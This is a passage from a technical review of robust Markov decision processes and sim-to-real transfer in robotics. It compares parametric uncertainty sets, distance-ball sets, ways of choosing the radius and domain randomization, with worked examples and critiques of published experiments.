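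The formula still leaves a joint search over b and k. Kumar and colleagues point out that the general NP-hardness proof relies on sets with many linear constraints and doesn't carry over to a ball with one limit. This removes one reason to think the problem intractable but doesn't prove that an efficient algorithm exists, and they call the problem "potentially tractable". Their evaluation method beat brute-force search for the worst kernel, but their tests covered computation and not realistic shifts. Finding a good policy takes more computation than evaluating one. The known gradient method needs the worst kernel at every iteration, and it is guaranteed to get within ε of the best policy after on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations.

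The derivation also assumes a radius small enough that every kernel in the ball has valid probabilities, which is a severe restriction when failures are rare. In the ten-step task, the nominal failure probability is 0.01, so the radius can't exceed about 0.014, but degrading a single step moves the kernel by 0.127. If the nominal model assigns zero probability to a transition that the ball lets vary, no positive radius satisfies the assumption.

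These results all concern discounted returns. Grand-Clément and colleagues report that, for long-run average reward, researchers have obtained a Bellman equation only for unichain problems, in which every policy ends up in a single group of recurring states. They leave open which uncertainty sets allow dynamic programming for average reward.

### Shared parameters

A parametric set states the common cause directly. Its transition probabilities are known expressions in a few unknown quantities, and a kernel belongs to the set only if one choice of those quantities produces all of it. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, show how to learn such a set from data. Their example is a Mars rover that collects samples while its controller talks to it over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, communication succeeds with probability

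v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂.

The weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the position and are known. The reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

The usual approach counts successes at each position and computes a separate confidence interval for each probability. Schnitzer and colleagues first pool the data from transitions that share an expression, then compute the same kind of intervals. Each interval from l to u gives the constraint l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u on the parameters, and the values of θ that satisfy all the constraints form a confidence region. If the intervals hold jointly with 99.9% confidence, the lower bound computed over the region also holds with 99.9% confidence.

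For example, a rover might have three positions. At A the success probability is 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, and the data give an interval of 0.60–0.70. At B it is 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂, with an interval of 0.65–0.75. At C it is 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂, but the rover has never been there, so the interval is 0–1. The probability at C always equals twice the probability at A minus the probability at B, so the intervals at A and B limit it to 0.45–0.75.

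Optimising against the region itself is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose it in larger sets that are rectangular and easier to solve:

| Set | A | B | C | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate intervals | 0.60–0.70 | 0.65–0.75 | 0–1 | none |
| Parameter-wise projection | 0.48–0.82 | 0.56–0.84 | 0.40–0.80 | two linear programs per parameter |
| Expression-wise projection | 0.60–0.70 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.45–0.75 | two linear programs per distinct expression |

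The parameter-wise projection finds the smallest and largest value of each θ and lets each θ vary independently between those limits. This drops the constraint that θ₂ must be low when θ₁ is high, so the ranges at A and B are wider than the data alone would give. The expression-wise projection finds the smallest and largest value of each transition probability over the whole region, so its ranges are never wider than the separate intervals.

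A tighter relaxation keeps the full set of next-state distributions that the region allows for each state-action pair. It requires solving a linear program for every pair in every sweep, or listing the region's corners, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In the three-position example, it gives the same ranges as the expression-wise projection because each action there has two outcomes and therefore only one free probability. The two relaxations can differ when an action has three or more outcomes.

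All these relaxations let the adversary use different values of θ in different places. It can set A to 0.60, B to 0.65 and C to 0.45, even though the true relation would then make C 0.55. So the improvement over separate intervals comes from learning more from the same data.

If the expressions contain products of parameters, the region's boundaries are curved. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and bound it by linear inequalities called McCormick envelopes. This enlarges the region slightly but keeps the floor valid. The approach also extends to ellipsoidal regions, which can represent a link between θ₁ and θ₂ that a box ignores. The linear programs then become second-order cone programs, which are harder to solve but still tractable.

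### The measured gain in tightness

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the relaxations on six families of benchmark problems. They drew 100,000 trajectories from a known true model, choosing actions uniformly at random, and built each set at 99.9% confidence. For the policy that is optimal in the true model, they then computed the worst and best value over each set. The relative gap is the difference between the two, divided by the policy's true value. These are the results for the largest version of each problem, with running times in seconds:

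| Problem (states) | Separate intervals | Parameter-wise | Expression-wise | Tightest relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft (294,458) | 0.36 (688 s) | 0.47 (878 s) | 0.12 (883 s) | 0.09 (4,464 s) |
| Betting game (93,825) | 3.98 (25 s) | 0.15 (38 s) | 0.15 (53 s) | 0.15 (38 s) |
| Engagement (19,994) | 0.15 (70 s) | 15.63 (58 s) | 0.06 (66 s) | 0.06 (95 s) |
| Mars rover (1,749,083) | 1.42 (2,169 s) | 1.42 (2,554 s) | 0.06 (2,306 s) | over 2 hours |
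| Glider (4,757) | 464.04 (53 s) | 0.01 (4 s) | 0.01 (49 s) | over 2 hours |
| Parallel betting (151,556) | 3.39 (21 s) | 0.22 (666 s) | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

The gain is clearest for the rover, whose benchmark version has six parameters rather than two. With separate intervals, the guaranteed range for the policy's success probability is only 0 to 0.877. The expression-wise projection narrows this to 0.599–0.635 and takes 6% longer. On the smallest rover problem, with 191,868 states, the gap falls from 1.59 to 0.05 while the running time rises from 92 to 115 seconds.

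The expression-wise projection takes a lot of computation when there are many distinct expressions. On parallel betting, which has 185,209, only the cruder parameter-wise projection improved on the intervals within the time limit. That projection is unreliable elsewhere, with a gap of 15.63 on the engagement problem. The results for the middle-sized glider problem need correcting or explaining, because the interval model's lower bound is 62.3 but the upper bounds from the tighter sets are about 59, which contradicts the proven order of the sets.

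In a second experiment, the agent used each model to decide where to explore while it was still learning. With the tightest relaxation, it needed as few as a tenth as many trajectories as with separate intervals to guarantee the same performance.

Both experiments generated data from a model with exactly the structure the method assumed, and tested the policies on that same model. They measure how much it helps to know the right links, but they include no deployment shift.

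### When the assumed links are wrong

The main objection to coupled sets is that the designer has to know in advance how errors in different states depend on each other. A wrong link can exclude a correlated shift, which rectangularity never does.

Suppose position C lies in a crater whose walls block part of the signal, so communication there succeeds only 30% of the time. The separate interval of 0–1 contains this value, but the parametric range of 0.45–0.75 does not. The method narrowed the range most where there were no data, and the range there depended entirely on the assumed expression.

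Schnitzer and colleagues' method includes a partial check on the assumed structure. If no value of θ satisfies all the constraints, the region is empty. When the structure is right and the confidence level is 99.9%, this happens with a probability of at most 0.1%, so an empty region is strong evidence that the structure is wrong. The designer can then go back to the separate intervals. A purely rectangular model has no such check, because its intervals don't have to be consistent with one another.

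How much the check can detect depends on the data. If the rover visits C 100 times and succeeds 30 times, the 95% interval for C is 0.21–0.40. That interval doesn't overlap 0.45–0.75, so the region is empty and the check detects the error. If the rover visits C 10 times and succeeds 3 times, the interval is 0.07–0.65. The region is then not empty, and the method narrows C to 0.45–0.65, which still excludes the true value. With no visits, the check cannot detect the crater.

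The check also tests only the conditions under which the rover collected the data. If a channel weakens later, the old region can be consistent with the data and still miss the new θ. A correct structure helps here because the designer can widen the region to cover the change. If θ₁ may fall by 0.2, success may fall by 0.10 at A, 0.16 at B and 0.04 at C. From one judgement about the channel, the designer can derive a consistent shift at every position, including those the rover has never visited. With separate intervals, the designer would have to guess each change.

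A designer who is unsure of the structure can compute the floor with and without it. The difference is the part of the guarantee that depends on the assumed links. The interval model in these experiments still relies on some structure, though less, because it pools transitions with identical expressions. For the largest rover problem, the two floors are 0.599 and 0, so a designer who doubts the expressions has no useful guarantee until the rover collects more data.

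## Distance balls around an estimated model

A designer who doesn't know which errors occur together can still guess how far the real transition probabilities may lie from the nominal ones. The usual uncertainty set is then a ball, which contains every next-state distribution within a chosen radius of the nominal one. Most work gives each state-action pair its own ball, so the overall set is sa-rectangular. Its contents depend on the distance measure, the radius and the nominal model.

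### Four distances

Let p be the nominal distribution over next states after some action, and q another distribution. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, and Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, both build sets from four measures:

- Total variation (TV) is half the sum of |q(s′) − p(s′)| over all next states s′. It equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q, and it lies between 0 and 1.
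- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of q(s′) × ln( q(s′) / p(s′) ).
- Chi-squared divergence is the sum of (q(s′) − p(s′))² / p(s′). (Lu and colleagues use half this value, so radii from different papers may not be comparable.)
- Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn p into q. It needs a measure of distance between states, such as metres.

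Suppose a delivery robot drives down a hallway to a stopping point. In the nominal model it stops there with probability 0.9 and 10 cm short with probability 0.1. It never rolls on to a staircase 2 m further along. These outcomes are worth 100, 80 and 0, so the nominal average is 98. On the real floor, the robot stops short 20% of the time. The table shows the smallest ball of each kind that contains this shift, and what else the adversary can do within it:

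| Distance | Radius | Highest chance of the stairs | Worst average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 10% | 88 |
| KL | 0.044 | 0 | 96 |
| Chi-squared | 0.111 | 0 | 96 |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 m | 0.5% | 96 |

In the KL and chi-squared balls, the adversary can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already allows. In the TV ball, it can move 10% of the probability to any outcome, and moving it to the stairs counts the same as moving it to a spot 10 cm short. In the Wasserstein ball, the further it moves probability, the less it can move.

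KL and chi-squared balls differ mainly in how far they let the adversary raise the probability of rare outcomes. If the nominal model gave the stairs a probability of 0.1%, the adversary could raise it to 2.1% within the KL ball and to 1.2% within the chi-squared ball.

### One change in friction

A block pushed at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity. If the block stops at 1.00 m in the nominal model and the real floor has about 2% less friction, the real block stops at 1.02 m. If both stopping points have Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and their means are d apart, the KL divergence between the two distributions is d²/(2σ²), the chi-squared divergence is exp(d²/σ²) − 1, and the TV distance is 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

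| Noise in the stopping point | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.02 m |
| 0.01 m | 0.68 | 2 | 53.6 | 0.02 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 m |

The floor changes by the same amount in every row. TV, KL and chi-squared measure that change relative to the noise, so the same physical error gives a larger distance when the simulator is more precise. TV also stops distinguishing between shifts once the distributions barely overlap. Without noise, a block that stops at 1.02 m and one that stops at 5 m are both at a TV distance of 1 from the nominal block.

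A ball large enough to contain the friction change may also contain many other changes. With 1 cm of noise, the TV ball lets the adversary send 68% of blocks anywhere. A KL ball of radius 2 contains one floor on which the block always stops at least 1.1 cm too far and another on which it always stops at least 1.1 cm short.

The Wasserstein ball suits this shift best, but its radius limits the average displacement, not the largest, so a ball of radius 0.02 m allows 2% of blocks to land a metre away. Lu and colleagues define a family of these distances in which higher orders penalise long moves more heavily. At order 2, the same radius allows only 0.04% of blocks to land a metre away.

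Small physical changes can also have large effects. If the table ends at 1.01 m and the floor is 0.8 m below, the nominal block stays on the table and the real one falls off. The Wasserstein distance between these outcomes is at least 0.8 m, so a ball of radius 0.02 m contains only models in which the block falls with a probability of at most 2.5%.

In *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider measuring the distance between two states by the difference in their values. Moving the block along the table would then count as a short distance, and dropping it as a long one. These values depend on the unknown real dynamics, so Awad and colleagues substitute values from the training model. Their error bound then grows by a factor that depends on how inaccurate the differences between those values are. The factor is infinite if two states have equal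 values in the training model but different values in the real system.

### Outcomes the nominal model rules out

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. KL and chi-squared balls contain only distributions whose support lies within that of the nominal model, because both divergences are infinite otherwise. Increasing the radius therefore cannot add an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model.

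*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out the extreme case, in which the nominal model gives an action a single certain outcome and a KL ball restricted to the nominal support contains only the nominal distribution. A KL ball around a noise-free simulator therefore gives no protection at any radius. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) runs into the same obstacle when constructing difficult test problems. Earlier problems of this kind had states that the agent could never leave under the nominal model, so any perturbation would break the support condition. The paper adds a small error to the nominal kernel to avoid this.

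A designer can do the same by giving every plausible outcome a small nominal probability. The staircase example, with its nominal probability of 0.1%, shows that the choice of outcomes then matters as much as the radius.

The support condition also has a practical benefit. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) relies on an assumption that KL and chi-squared balls satisfy automatically, but TV balls satisfy only under a further condition. Without this assumption, an agent that learns by interacting with the nominal environment may need exponentially many samples. One reason is that the agent cannot learn what happens in a state that the nominal environment never lets it reach, although the adversary could send it there.

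Some papers therefore impose the condition on other balls too. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) uses TV balls in which states with zero nominal probability must stay at zero. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) explains that without such a restriction, the adversary in a ball based on an Lp distance can always reach any chosen group of states with positive probability in one step. No policy could then be certain of avoiding a hazard, even if the radius were tiny.

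### A small risk at every step

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step while it survives, and the nominal model contains no danger. A TV ball of radius 0.05 lets the adversary send 5% of the probability to a catastrophic state at each step. The chance of surviving 100 steps is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To guarantee a 90% chance of survival, the radius could be at most about 0.001. But covering the small friction change requires a radius of 0.68 with 1 cm of noise, or 0.16 with 5 cm. No radius both covers that change and gives a useful guarantee over 100 steps.

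A simpler set shows what this kind of caution does to a policy. In the contamination set, a fraction δ of the probability may go anywhere and the rest follows the nominal model. It lies inside the TV ball of radius δ. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the worst next-state value as (1 − δ) times the nominal average plus δ times the lowest value of any state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the robust Bellman equation becomes

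v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − δ) × sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ] + γδ × min v.

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the nominal model with a discount factor of γ(1 − δ). At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, that factor is 0.9405, and the guaranteed return of the agent that earns 1 per step falls from 100 to 16.8. Guarding against this set makes the agent discount the future more heavily, but doesn't lead it to avoid any particular hazard.

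The effect can make a robot choose the riskier route. The warehouse robot's nominal model gives the ramp a success probability of 0.9. Suppose damp weather lowers it to 0.7, so the ramp is worth 70 and the corridor, which never fails, is still worth 72.9. A TV ball of radius 0.2 around every action contains this shift. But it also includes models in which the robot tips over with probability 0.2 on each of the four corridor moves. This lowers the corridor's worst value to 0.8⁴ × 72.9, or about 30, so the robust policy takes the ramp.

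A KL ball of radius 0.154 also contains the shift and leads to the right choice. The corridor moves are deterministic, so the adversary can't change them, and the worst-case values are 70 for the ramp and 72.9 for the corridor. The support condition helps here because the corridor cannot fail in reality. If a pallet could fall into the corridor and the simulator left that out, the KL ball would leave it out too. A designer who knows which actions are reliable could instead keep the TV ball and give those actions a radius of zero.

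### Setting the radius

Theoretical work usually takes the radius as given. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "prescribed", and Dam and colleagues treat it as a design choice that should make the ball cover the real system. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a bound on the distance between the true and estimated kernels, and its guarantee depends on how good that bound is.

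Training data can supply a radius for estimation error. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) refers to formulas for the radius of a Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. For an action with two outcomes, the TV distance is the difference in success probability. The 95% intervals from the warehouse robot's dry trials therefore give TV radii of 0.059 after 100 trials and 0.006 after 10,000.

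Deployment adds a second distance. By the triangle inequality,

TV(deployed system, estimate) ≤ TV(deployed system, training system) + TV(training system, estimate).

For the damp floor, where the ramp works 60% of the time, the first term on the right is 0.3. Increasing the number of dry trials from 100 to 10,000 therefore lowers the safe radius only from 0.359 to 0.306. Petrik and Russell use Bayesian inference to optimise both the size and the position of the set. This can make the set less conservative, but the set covers a deployment shift only if the prior or the data contain information about that shift.

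Physical tolerances are a better source for the radius. Awad and colleagues consider systems whose next state is a function of the state, action and physical parameters, plus noise. If a parameter change of size ε moves the next state by at most Lε, the Wasserstein distance between the original and changed next-state distributions is at most Lε. For the block on a long table, a friction tolerance of 2% gives a radius of about 0.02 m. The method fails at the table's edge, where an arbitrarily small change in friction can make the block fall, so no finite L exists.

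The resulting ball also includes behavior that no single friction value would produce, such as a block that stops 2 cm to one side, or one that slides too far on one push and too short on the next. To convert the radius to TV, Awad and colleagues divide it by the smallest distance between two states. On a grid with 10 cm spacing, a radius of 2 cm becomes a TV radius of 0.2. On a 1 cm grid it becomes 2, which gives no information because TV distance can't exceed 1.

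Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, take a few kernels, for instance from a simulator run at different parameter values, and allow any mixture of them in each state, so they don't have to choose a radius. If a block always stops at 1.00 m under one kernel and at 1.02 m under another, the set includes a kernel under which it stops at each point half the time, but not one under which it always stops at 1.01 m. The parameter values therefore have to be close enough together.

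Experimenters often tune the radius against shifts they created themselves. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested radii from 1 to 50 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A small radius was enough at a noise level of 0.05. At 0.2, a radius of 1 was too small, but raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) did the same in a small coordination game. Under a large transition shift, the average return was 0.037 without robust training, 0.214 with a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 with a radius of 0.2. Larger radii added little, and robust training performed somewhat worse in the unshifted game. Each average comes from only three training runs, but the jump from 0.037 to 0.214 is large.

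The experiments in *Scalable Robust MCTS* give the planner a different slip probability from the environment's, then set the radius so that the ball contains the true model. Because this setup guarantees coverage, the tests can show that a suitable radius helps, but not how to find one when the shift is unknown.

### Measuring the gap on a real system

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) comes closer to measuring the radius. The method randomly samples N pairs, each a state and a control input, compares the real system with the simulator on each, and records the largest discrepancy. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new pair from the same distribution will have a discrepancy no larger than that maximum with probability at least 1 − ε. With 59 pairs, the designer can be 95% confident that the maximum covers at least 95% of new pairs. Covering 99%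 at the same confidence takes 299 pairs.

A robust MDP needs the ball's guarantee to hold for every state-action pair, but the measurement may miss 5% of them, and a new policy may visit those pairs often. The measurement also describes the system only under the test conditions.

Two projects on legged robots measure the Wasserstein distance between hardware and simulation data, but use it to tune the simulator. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) compares simulated and real runs of the same commands. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) computes the distance separately for each joint and averages the results. That average can be a useful target for tuning, but it would be unsafe as the radius of an uncertainty set. It can be zero even when the joints move together in simulation and in opposite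 directions on the robot, as long as each joint's own distribution matches.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance in a safety bound. A robot's real expected cost, for instance from collisions, is at most its expected cost in simulation plus a penalty proportional to the distance between simulator and reality in the states it visits. The researchers acknowledge that only real data could supply this distance, so their algorithm instead uses how much simulators with different parameters disagree about the next state.

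On a real race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, the resulting policies stayed within the cost limit, while policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded it. These tests support the substitute for those two robots, but in general it requires reality to be close to the simulators. If the simulators all omit the same effect, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small where it should be large.

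### Moving the centre

Awad and colleagues avoid a large radius by moving the centre of the ball towards the deployed system, which they call the target. They assume a few recorded transitions from the target and some side information about how it relates to the training system, or source. For each state-action pair, they consider the distributions that satisfy the side information, choose the one that makes the recorded transitions most likely, and put a TV ball around it.

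The side information can be a limit on the distance between source and target, on the change in an average quantity such as velocity, or on the ratio of target to source probabilities. It can also be a list of parameters the two systems share. The ratio limit again requires the support condition, so Awad and colleagues add a small probability to every source outcome when the supports may differ.

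Because the recorded transitions come from the target, more of them really do reduce the distance that matters. If source and target share all but d₀ of the model's parameters, a radius of

L × C₀ × √(d₀ / n)

covers the target with a chosen probability, where n is the number of target samples per state-action pair, L measures how strongly the parameters affect the kernel, and C₀ is a constant. Reducing the unknown parameters from four to two, as in one of the experiments, gives the same radius with half as many samples. But the theorem only states that a suitable C₀ exists, and the main robust experiments use a fixed radius of 0.1.

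With very few samples, centring the ball on the estimate instead of the source can double the radius it needs. If side information places the target within a distance d of the source, a ball around the source needs a radius of at most d. The estimate also lies within d of the source, so it may be up to 2d from the target. Awad and colleagues also bound the loss in robust value from using the estimate, at 4δ/(1 − γ)² for rewards between 0 and 1, where δ is the largest TV error in any state-action pair. At γ = 0.9 this is 400δ, but no policy can earn more than 10, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.025.

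The experiments cover six standard tasks: Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking, Taxi, CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum. Awad and colleagues drew between 1 and 10,000 target samples per state-action pair and averaged the results over 20 runs. Adding side information to the samples improved performance in the target, and the best variant beat four existing methods, with and without a robust ball.

A ball around the source, large enough to contain the target and the ball of radius 0.1 around it, performed poorly because the shifts are large. In Frozen Lake, a move goes in the intended direction about 12% of the time in the source and 58% in the target. Based on the probabilities that Awad and colleagues give, the TV distance between source and target for an ordinary move is about 0.46 in Frozen Lake, 0.57 in Cliff Walking and 0.56 in Taxi. With the extra 0.1, the adversary in Frozen Lake could redirect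 56% of the probability at every move.

The side information in these tests was unrealistically good. Awad and colleagues set the distance limits to the true distances between source and target. The best variant capped each target probability at the sum of its true value and its source value, which reveals much about the target probabilities. Among the competing methods, only importance-weighted fitted Q-iteration had comparable help, because it received the true probability ratios.

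The shifts were artificial too. In the three grid tasks, both source and target sometimes move the agent to an arbitrary square, which doesn't resemble a change in friction or load. The results are good evidence that accurate side information makes a few target samples more useful, but the experiments don't test inaccurate side information. If the true target violates one of the limits set by that information, the estimate can't reach it, however many samples the designer collects.

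## Ranges of simulator parameters and robot transfer failures

A ball wide enough to cover a small change in friction also contains behaviour that no single friction value would produce. Domain randomization avoids this by varying the simulator's friction setting. It is the most common way to prepare a robot's policy for the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a simulator and the physical system and the resulting loss of performance. It works best when some simulator setting reproduces the real shift, but robots also fail for reasons that no setting reproduces.

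### Averages, bad tails and worst cases

Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as friction, mass and motor delay, and let P_ξ be the kernel that the simulator produces with those settings. The ranges of ξ define a parametric set. The designer also picks a distribution D over the ranges, often a uniform one. Training draws a new ξ for each episode and looks for the policy with the best average return:

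max over π of E[ R(π, P_ξ) ], with ξ drawn from D.

Each draw of friction or mass applies everywhere for the whole episode, so the links between states survive.

The average is not the robust objective, which takes the minimum over ξ. Between the two lies a tail objective, which averages the return over the worst fraction α of the draws. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. Take the warehouse robot again, with a ramp that works with probability p and a corridor worth 72.9. If p is uniform between 0.7 and 0.95, the choice of objective decides the route:

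| Objective | Value of the ramp | Route chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 82.5 | ramp |
| Worst 25% of draws | 73.1 | ramp |
| Worst 10% of draws | 71.3 | corridor |
| Worst case | 70 | corridor |

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes two methods that train policies for difficult conditions rather than average ones. EPOpt optimises performance on the worst cases in an ensemble of simulated models, and robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second agent to apply destabilising forces. He and Xu judge that such caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily.

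Training a robot for average performance doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance in each condition, so the robot can do badly even in conditions inside its training ranges. For example, it still takes the ramp in conditions where the ramp works only 70% of the time.

Training samples combinations of extreme values less often as the number of parameters grows. If it draws six parameters independently and uniformly, all six fall in the worst tenth of their ranges about once in a million episodes. On a real robot, a single cause can shift several parameters together. A cold morning thickens the grease in every joint and weakens the battery, which may push all six into the worst tenth at once. The uncertainty set contains this case, but it has almost no effect on the average return in training.

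### Ranges in three robot studies

Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *M3imic*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints to copy recorded human motion. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg, to walk at a commanded speed. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained a Franka Panda arm to push a box to a target. These are their main ranges:

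| Quantity | G1 humanoid | TOCABI humanoid | Panda arm and box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | 0.1 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.4 times default | 0.1 to 0.5 with the tool, 0.2 to 0.8 with the table |
| Mass | base −0.8 to +1.2 kg | links 0.6 to 1.4 times default | box 0.1 to 1 kg |
| Centre of mass | ±10 cm | ±3 cm | ±4 cm |
| Pushes | up to 0.5 m/s | up to 0.5 m/s | none |
| Timing | none listed | delay of 0 to 10 ms | actions last 40 to 60 ms |
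| Sensor noise | joint angle ±0.01 rad, joint speed ±0.5 rad/s | included, size not stated | position 3 mm, angle 0.05 rad (standard deviations) |

The ranges are wide for some parameters and narrow for others. The G1's friction can vary by a factor of 16, but adding a 3 kg battery to its base would put it outside the mass range. People still choose most ranges by experience, and He and Xu call them "largely empirical".

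The G1 policy danced, ran and walked backwards on the physical robot without further training. Lu, Zheng and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials they ran, and they didn't train a policy without randomization. The result shows that a policy trained with these ranges can transfer, but it doesn't show how much the ranges contributed.

### What the parameters can reproduce

Cha and colleagues give a precise account of what randomized parameters can and cannot cover. A simulator computes a robot's motion from an equation of the form

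M q̈ + C + G + τ_contact = τ_motor.

Here q̈ is the acceleration of the joints and M their inertia. C collects the forces that arise from motion, G is gravity, τ_contact is the effect of touching the ground and τ_motor is the torque that the motors deliver. Changing the simulator's parameters changes each of these terms by some amount Δ. Moving all the changes to the right-hand side leaves the original robot with an extra torque:

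M₀ q̈ + C₀ + G₀ + τ₀_contact = τ_command + τ_DR,

τ_DR = Δτ_motor − ΔM q̈ − ΔC − ΔG − Δτ_contact.

(Cha and colleagues print the motor term with a minus sign as well. This looks like a slip and doesn't affect the argument.)

Randomizing parameters is therefore equivalent to disturbing the joint torques of one fixed robot. Each parameter setting gives one state-dependent disturbance, and the parameter ranges give a family of disturbances. Cha and colleagues conclude that domain randomization transfers only if the real disturbance belongs to this family. This is the coverage condition, expressed in torques instead of transition probabilities.

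Widening the ranges enlarges the family, but only with disturbances of the same form. A mismatch that no setting of the existing parameters can reproduce is a structural error. Friction inside a joint is a good example. Suppose the simulator models it as a constant plus a damping term that grows with speed:

friction = b + c × speed, with b and c at least 0.

In many real joints, friction is high at the start of a movement, drops once the parts slide, and then rises with speed. Engineers call this the Stribeck effect. Suppose a joint resists with 5 Nm near standstill, 3 Nm at 0.5 rad/s and 4 Nm at 2 rad/s. The simulator's formula can't fall as speed rises, so however wide the ranges for b and c are, every choice is wrong by 1 Nm or more at one of these speeds.

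Gear hysteresis is even harder to reproduce in simulation. TOCABI drives its joints through harmonic drives, gears with a flexible toothed ring. When these gears flex, their torque depends on whether the load has been rising or falling, so the same joint angle and speed can produce different torques. A simulator that doesn't track recent loading can't reproduce this at any parameter setting.

Contact compliance, the give in soft ground or a rubber sole, differs from both because the simulator may have a parameter for it. Cha and colleagues point out that contact softness often can't be varied during training. In that case a mat is outside the family for practical reasons, and a simulator with adjustable softness could include it by giving softness a range, as with other parameters.

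### Random networks in place of parameters

Cha and colleagues replaced the randomized physical parameters, except motor delay, with small neural networks that disturb the robot. At the start of each training episode, they drew a network's weights at random and kept them fixed until the episode ended. The network took the simulated robot's state as input and returned torques of up to 50 Nm at each joint and forces of up to 80 N on the body. They trained the policy to walk under many different disturbances and did not fit the networks to real data.

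The networks have no constant terms, so a zero input gives a zero disturbance. This reflects an assumption that the simulator is most accurate when the robot is at rest in its default pose, without contact or motor torque. Half of the simulated robots train without disturbance, which Cha and colleagues found necessary for learning a proper gait.

This family of disturbances should leave out fewer real shifts than parameter ranges do, but it also includes many torques that no motor or floor would produce. It still can't represent hysteresis with a longer memory, because the disturbance depends only on the current state and the previous command. Random networks of this kind also tend to vary smoothly, so few of them would produce a sharp friction peak near standstill.

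In simulation, Cha and colleagues compared the networks with parameter randomization and with random force injection, which adds random forces to the joints and here also varied the motor constant by ±20%. The robot had to walk at 0.8 m/s. The table gives its average speed in m/s:

| Test condition | Randomized parameters | Random forces | Random networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal robot | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
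| Maximum joint damping and friction | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet | all three policies fell within 6 s | 0.31, two of three fell | 0.47, none fell |

The springs represent unmodelled flexibility, and no parameter in the training ranges could reproduce their effect. They also exceeded the networks' limits, since a spring with a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian applies more than 50 Nm once a joint moves 0.2 rad (about 11°) from its starting angle. The policy still walked, but at less than half its normal speed, so training on a broad family gave some protection against conditions outside that family.

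The low nominal speed for randomized parameters needs explaining, because another nominal test at the same command gave a root-mean-square speed error of 0.20 m/s, which implies an average speed of at least 0.6 m/s. Cha and colleagues also describe the half-and-half split only for the two methods that inject forces, so the methods may have differed in how much they trained without disturbances. The table may therefore overstate the weakness of parameter randomization.

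Another test used 2,048 simulated robots per method, with a commanded speed of 0.4 m/s. With parameters drawn from the ranges used in training, the policies trained on those ranges succeeded in 94.1% of episodes and the network policies in 99.7%. When Cha and colleagues widened the ranges by 10%, success fell to 89.5% and 98.4%. Wider training ranges would have included these new values, but the network policies succeeded more often even though the robot's mass and friction were not varied during their training.

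On the physical TOCABI, policies from all three methods walked across an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. They followed 16-second commands of up to 0.5 m/s about equally well, and parameter randomization did best at turning. The friction and flexing of the robot's 100:1 gears are hard to model, and its simulator used simplified actuators. If the transfer condition were strictly necessary, any effect missing from the simulator should have made the policies fail. They still walked, so some structural errors are evidently small enough for a policy to tolerate.

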